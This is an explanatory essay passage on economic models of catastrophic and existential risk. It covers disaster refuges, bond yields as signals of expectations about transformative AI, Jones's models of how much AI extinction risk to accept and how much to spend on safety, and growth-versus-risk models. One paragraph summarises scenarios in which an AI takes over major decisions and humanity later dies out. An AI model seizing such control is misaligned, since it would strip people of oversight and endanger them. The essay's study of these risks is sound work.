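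Hanson suspects that large disasters do extra harm through social collapse. Modern production depends on specialised systems such as electricity, water and transport, and a long failure in one can stop the rest. People also cooperate partly to protect their reputations, which matter less when the future is in doubt. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe might take one to save his life, and once others expect this, they stop making investments that thieves could steal. The estimates for earthquakes, where α is about 1 for the energy released but 0.41 for deaths, fit this account, though Hanson says they do not prove it.

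To estimate the risk of extinction, Hanson had to extend the power law well beyond the data. The Second World War, the deadliest on record, killed about 3% of the world's population. If everyone is equally vulnerable, any disaster strong enough to kill most people will almost certainly kill everyone, and Hanson's curve for wars gives about a one in 1,000 chance of this each year. If people vary greatly in how well they can resist, because some are remote, healthy or well supplied, the chance that nobody survives drops below one in three million. The war records fit both figures, so the 3,000-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how much people's ability to resist varies.

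Refuges make sense only if people vary in this way, because otherwise a disaster would hardly ever leave a population close to the minimum for recovery. Hanson set that minimum at 100 people living near each other, since groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. In his second case, there is a one in 500,000 chance each year that fewer than 100 people remain. Halving the minimum would protect humanity as much as cutting the frequency of disasters by a quarter. Hanson says that reducing it from 1,000 to 10, perhaps with a sperm bank, would be like making disasters fifty times rarer, but his formula gives a factor of only about seven (100⁰·⁴¹ ≈ 6.6).

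He imagines secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine. Modern machines would soon break down without an industrial economy to repair them, so he suggests filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they already use. They might take turns living there and in a protected region where they could practice their skills. Their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

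Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, agree that refuges could keep some people alive and help them rebuild, if the refuges meet certain design criteria, including isolation. Refuges are probably cheap compared with what they might save, but they would help only in a disaster that killed almost everyone outside and left a world the inhabitants could live in. Hanson calls his own analysis "very crude" and notes that other distributions may fit the records as well as a power law does.

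### Interest rates as evidence of expectations

If investors expect explosive growth or extinction, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should be higher. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this to test whether markets expect AI that either makes world output grow by more than 30% a year or kills everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so they lend less and borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the Ramsey formula, faster growth raises g, and a yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth may raise them while the risk of extinction lowers them.

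Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth has been associated with higher long-term real interest rates. They used data on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and 30 years of surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

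The evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, so applying it to 30% growth is an extrapolation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less useful, but new goods can make it more useful. Someone who expected to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life in 2050 would have an excellent reason to save. Uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because worried people save more.

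Other mechanisms could push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that a household's share of the machine workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In his main scenarios, one-year rates reach 10 to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

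Even if the basic theory is right, long-term rates respond weakly to moderate probabilities. Suppose investors put the chance that money will be worthless to them in 30 years at q, because everyone will be either dead or unimaginably rich. The price of a bond that pays out then falls by the fraction q, and its yearly rate rises by

−ln(1 − q) ÷ 30

A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, a 30% chance adds 1.2 and a 50% chance adds 2.3. This is another case of Weitzman's averaging, because the ordinary future supplies nearly all of the bond's value. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that "doom" and "bliss" affect asset prices identically in such a model, so nobody can tell from prices which one investors expect.

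Their later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), tested for the effect directly by examining US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the falls imply that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points.

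It would be odd for investors to think transformation less likely just as forecasters thought it was closer. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI might enrich wealthy people who save much of their income, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but also make the level of interest rates a less reliable guide to when investors expect transformative AI.

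Real rates have nevertheless risen sharply. According to Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026. The German article *US-Anleihen* (2026) puts it at 3.19% on 23 November, with the ten-year real yield at 2.78%. But the ten-year real yield had reached 4.41% in January 2000, when investors were not pricing in a global catastrophe.

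AI releases don't seem to explain the rise in the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rest is unexplained. Investors may learn about AI gradually, though, in which case short periods around releases would miss much of the effect. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes the selloff to heavy government debt and competition from companies borrowing to build AI. An AI boom can therefore raise rates through borrowing alone,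 even if lenders expect neither explosive growth nor extinction.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said that real rates were still within historical norms. He thought they ruled out a confident market forecast of 30% growth in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. The 30-year rate alone supports a weaker conclusion, because if it would have been 2% without AI, a rate of 3.19% is consistent with a 30% chance of doom or bliss within 30 years. Shorter bonds give a stricter test. A 30% chance within ten years would add about 3.6 percentage points to the ten-year rate, which is more than the entire rate in November 2026.

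## Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

Even if bond prices showed exactly how likely investors think explosive growth and extinction are, people would still have to decide how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of growth. Economists approach this choice by comparing the cost of a measure with what people would pay to lower their chance of dying, as governments already do for road safety and pollution rules.

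### Why richer people pay more for safety

As people get richer, each extra dollar improves their lives less, but they have at least as much to lose by dying. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, built this into growth theory in *Life and Growth* (2016), which concludes that a rich society may choose to grow much more slowly than it could, or even stop growing.

The argument depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

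How v changes with income depends on η, the number in the Ramsey formula that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value. If η is 1, economists call utility logarithmic, and v rises by only 1 each time consumption rises 2.7-fold. If η is 2, and c is consumption as a multiple of today's,

v = 7c − 1

so doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13.

Jones's simplest model, set out in a 2013 draft of the paper, is a game of Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research, which raises its consumption by a fraction g but has a small chance π of killing it. Research is worthwhile if g exceeds about πv. If research adds 2% to consumption and carries a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, people stop doing it when v reaches 20. That happens at three times today's consumption if η is 2, and at 1.2 million times if η is 1.

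Research can also save lives. In Jones's fuller model, scientists divide their time between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that reduce mortality. Concern for safety can then slow consumption growth, for example from 4% a year to 1%, but never stops it.

There is some evidence of this shift. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a rising share of research and spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these efforts mostly address risks to the people who pay for them, or to their neighbours. A patient who buys a heart operation gets nearly all the benefit, while someone who pays to make extinction less likely gets about one eight-billionth of it.

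### Forty years of a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but adds a hazard rate δ of human extinction. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then keep the higher consumption for ever. With logarithmic utility, and zero as the value of being dead, expected utility is proportional to

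(v + gT) × e^(−δT)

where v is today's value of 6. Another year of AI adds g to the first factor but brings a chance δ of losing everything. The best time to stop is when these balance, at g = δ(v + gT), which gives

T = 1/δ − v/g

The size of the population and the discount rate don't appear, because they scale the gains and the losses equally.

With a hazard of 1% a year and growth of 10%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55), and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

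The gamble is less attractive than the 55-fold rise suggests. It increases expected utility from 6 to about 6.7 (10 × 0.67), and a guaranteed doubling of consumption would increase it by almost the same amount. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would double consumption in 35 years.

The answer is also very sensitive to the hazard. At 2% a year, 1/δ is only 50, so T is negative and society should never start using the technology. It should do so only if the hazard is below g/v, or about 1.7% a year. Jones admits that his values for δ are "completely made up". A lower hazard can lead to a higher total risk, because society uses the technology for longer. At 0.5% a year, the formula gives 140 years of use, a 50% chance of extinction and consumption more than a million times today's. This result is a good reason to doubt logarithmic utility at such levels of wealth.

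### When utility has a ceiling

If η is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With η at 2, it is

7 − 1/c

which is 6 today and could never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore be worth only a sixth more than today's. At a hazard of 1%, society now stops after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. With η at 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

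Economists usually put η above 1, but they estimate it from ordinary differences in income. Nobody knows how much people would value a 55-fold rise, especially if it came with goods that nobody can buy today.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, depending on whether AI brings 10% growth or immediate infinite consumption, and on whether it also halves mortality:

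| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver about half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk is half as large, which matches the figure of 7.1%.

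Lower mortality matters so much because it adds years of life, and the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and a 1% mortality rate raises the effective discount rate to 2%. Halving mortality cuts that rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable and would alone justify a 25% risk of extinction.

The table compares using AI now with never using it, but Jones notes that it may be better to wait until research has made AI safer. When η is 2 and AI would make consumption infinite, his figures imply that waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the required reduction is at most about 0.7 points. A society that would accept a 25% risk if it could not wait could therefore still be right to pause for years. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*,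 Houlden's extension of the model, calculates the best length of pause directly. Its original code contained an error, and in the corrected version a pause is optimal in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to develop AI anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person.

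In his baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending would halve this risk, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of output in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, the United States spends about 3.5% of GDP on all research and development.

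Halving the initial risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure would be 5.9%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was so small or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar wasn't worth spending. Jones doesn't claim to know the exact right number (Gilson, 2026).

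The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, because nobody knows what a year's GDP would achieve in AI safety research. The first few billion dollars might do far more than the next few trillion. The case for spending much more than at present is therefore stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They also argue that standard cost–benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

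Growiec and Prettner apply Jones's two questions, how much risk to accept and how much to spend to avoid it, to several scenarios in which AI takes over the most important decisions. In the best one, a benevolent AI maximises human welfare in a fully automated economy. In others, humans die out, either immediately or later, through an accident that had been growing more likely or because the AI gains a new ability. The delay matters because people enjoy the growth until then. At Jones's combined discount rate of 2%, the loss from extinction 50 years after a takeover is about 37% of the loss from immediate extinction.

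Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. Only unbounded utility can reverse this preference, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Their growth rate of 20 to 30% raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to about 6% in Jones's formula, with η at 2 and no change in mortality. In a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If those estimates are roughly right, the decision is close even without counting accidents and deliberate misuse, which Growiec and Prettner leave out.

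### Growing through the danger

Jones treats AI as a new risk in a world that would otherwise be safe. But if existing technology is already dangerous, stopping isn't safe either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) therefore ask how growth affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe.

The argument starts from a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity must cross a dangerous range of technologies where the hazard is 0.1% a year. If this takes 200 years, the total risk is 18%. At twice the pace it takes 100 years, and the risk is 9.5%. Faster progress may raise the hazard sooner, but people spend less time at each dangerous level. If no safe level lies ahead, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. It is also certain if technology stands still at a level with any hazard.

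The fuller model adds a planner who can trade consumption for safety:

hazard = k Aᵃ xᵇ

A is the highest consumption that technology allows, x is the fraction that people actually consume, and k is a constant. The remaining fraction, 1 − x, represents safety spending and the output lost through bans on risky methods. In their simulation a is 1 and b is 2. Since consumption C equals Ax, the hazard is then

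k C² ÷ A

If A doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption and devote the rest to safety, the hazard halves. In Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, from 2020, the hazard also rose with consumption and fell with the output of a separate safety sector.

While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so safety spending grows and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that we already sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people did a century ago.

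The hazard falls quickly enough to allow permanent survival only if η is above 1. If η is exactly 1, the hazard is proportional to 1/t, where t is time. The total risk between years 200 and 400 is then the same as between years 100 and 200, and each doubling of t adds the same amount, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In the simulation, η is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1%. The hazard peaks around 2050, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65%. The formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Consumption growth slows to about 0.8% a year because a growing share of what people could consume goes to safety.

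In the model, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard by a tenth in every future year would raise it by about 2.9 points. These results support growth, but measures aimed directly at the hazard could easily matter more.

### When faster growth does not help

Faster growth can increase the total risk if some protection depends on the passage of time instead of technology. Treaties, for instance, may take decades to negotiate however advanced technology is. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazards of all future years add up to 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival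 is zero.

The result also changes if the danger comes from discovering technologies rather than from having them. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are equally dangerous whether they are run in one year or spread over ten. If running them together is more dangerous than running them separately, slower progress is safer. The planner's response can offset this, because some precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once. Protective equipment does not, since every laboratory needs its own.

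A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better if the risk of extinction is low now but would rise very high before falling. In the model, stagnation eventually leads to certain extinction, but this could take a very long time. A constant risk of 0.01% a year leaves a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and some people might reasonably prefer that to facing a 35% chance of catastrophe and then being safe.

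According to the abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Growth of 30% a year could well exceed that rate.

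### The risks of faster science

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Clancy considers the more immediate question of whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on average science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. But faster progress in biology also means terrorists could engineer deadly viruses sooner.

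If these viruses could not end civilisation, science would remain worthwhile as long as they killed less than about 0.15% of the world's population each year, or roughly 12 million people. The whole Covid-19 pandemic caused some 7 million recorded deaths. The forecasts Clancy uses come from Karger and colleagues' tournament of specialists and superforecasters, and they imply far fewer than 12 million deaths a year. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10%.

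The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The yearly extinction risk that Clancy derives from the specialists' forecasts is 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of the model, using the specialists' figure, speeding up science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare. Simply multiplying that threshold by 140 gives about 14,000 years for the superforecasters.

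Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but his model can't show which group is right. It does at least use considered estimates from people who had reasons to be careful, instead of an invented hazard. He also allows that science may eventually bring the danger under control, in which case faster science could shorten the perilous period, as in Aschenbrenner's model.

### Hazard rates nobody has measured

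History does little to narrow these estimates. People have lived with the risk of nuclear war between superpowers since 1949. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1%, humanity would still have had a 46% chance of surviving the 77 years to 2026. At 0.01%, the chance would have been 99%. Survival is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ by a factor of 100. The evidence is weaker still because nobody would be alive to observe extinction.

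The form of the hazard function is just as uncertain as its level. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* called the formula in Aschenbrenner's earlier model "a vast simplification" and judged its conclusions not very robust. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier model made consumption the source of danger, when technology plausibly drives the worst risks. If so, growing rich enough to give up some consumption might not reduce the risk much.

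Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered this by making the hazard rise directly with technology. But they still assume that b is greater than a, so better technology always lets people reduce the hazard without consuming less. If a is at least as large as b, a catastrophe is certain unless consumption shrinks to nothing. They correctly argue that growth then makes no difference to long-term survival, but it could still make a large difference to how many centuries humanity has left.

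### One planner or many rivals

All these models except Clancy's have a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone. But *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* points out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, so countries are likely to spend too little on it.

In Jones's spending model, dividing the world into separate countries can sharply reduce spending on safety. With his baseline figures applied to the whole world, a single planner spends 15.8% of output. Now suppose the world is split into equal countries, and each counts only its own citizens' lives and takes the others' spending as given. With two countries, each spends 8.3%. With five, none spends anything, because the first dollar buys a country's own citizens only about 85 cents' worth of safety. Jones calls his baseline selfish because it ignores future generations, but the planner still cares about everybody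 alive. Jones recognises that AI companies impose huge costs on others, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

Rivalry can also create danger directly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about a 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, argues that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

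Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could overturn their result, but think it would have to be severe and lasting. Their result requires only that policy eventually respond to the value of safety. Competition between states has lasted for centuries, however, so this condition is harder to meet than it may sound. They quote Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, which is about one dollar in every 850,000 of output. They think this figure leaves out most of the relevant effort, such as the cost of regulation and of preparing for smaller disasters.

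A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreement between rich and poor. With η at 2 and AI-driven growth of 10%, someone who consumes half the American average would gain from starting the technology if the hazard were below 4% a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is about 0.8%. At a hazard of 2%, the poorer person would want to go ahead and the richer person would not, though both would face the same risk of dying.

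### Counting future people

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. If the planner in his model counts even one future generation as large as today's population, the best level of spending on AI safety rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

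Greater concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with η at 2 and AI making infinite consumption possible, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. At the lower rate, halving mortality cuts the combined discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable, so a one in 11 chance of reaching it is enough.

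That last result depends on the assumption that births continue at the same rate. People who live longer then add to the population for ever, and the planner values the extra people as well as the longer lives. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being accepts a risk of up to 50%. But if the planet or its laws limited the total population, longer lives would mean fewer births. The same planner would gain nothing from the lower mortality, and the acceptable risk in the 91% case would fall back to about 3%.
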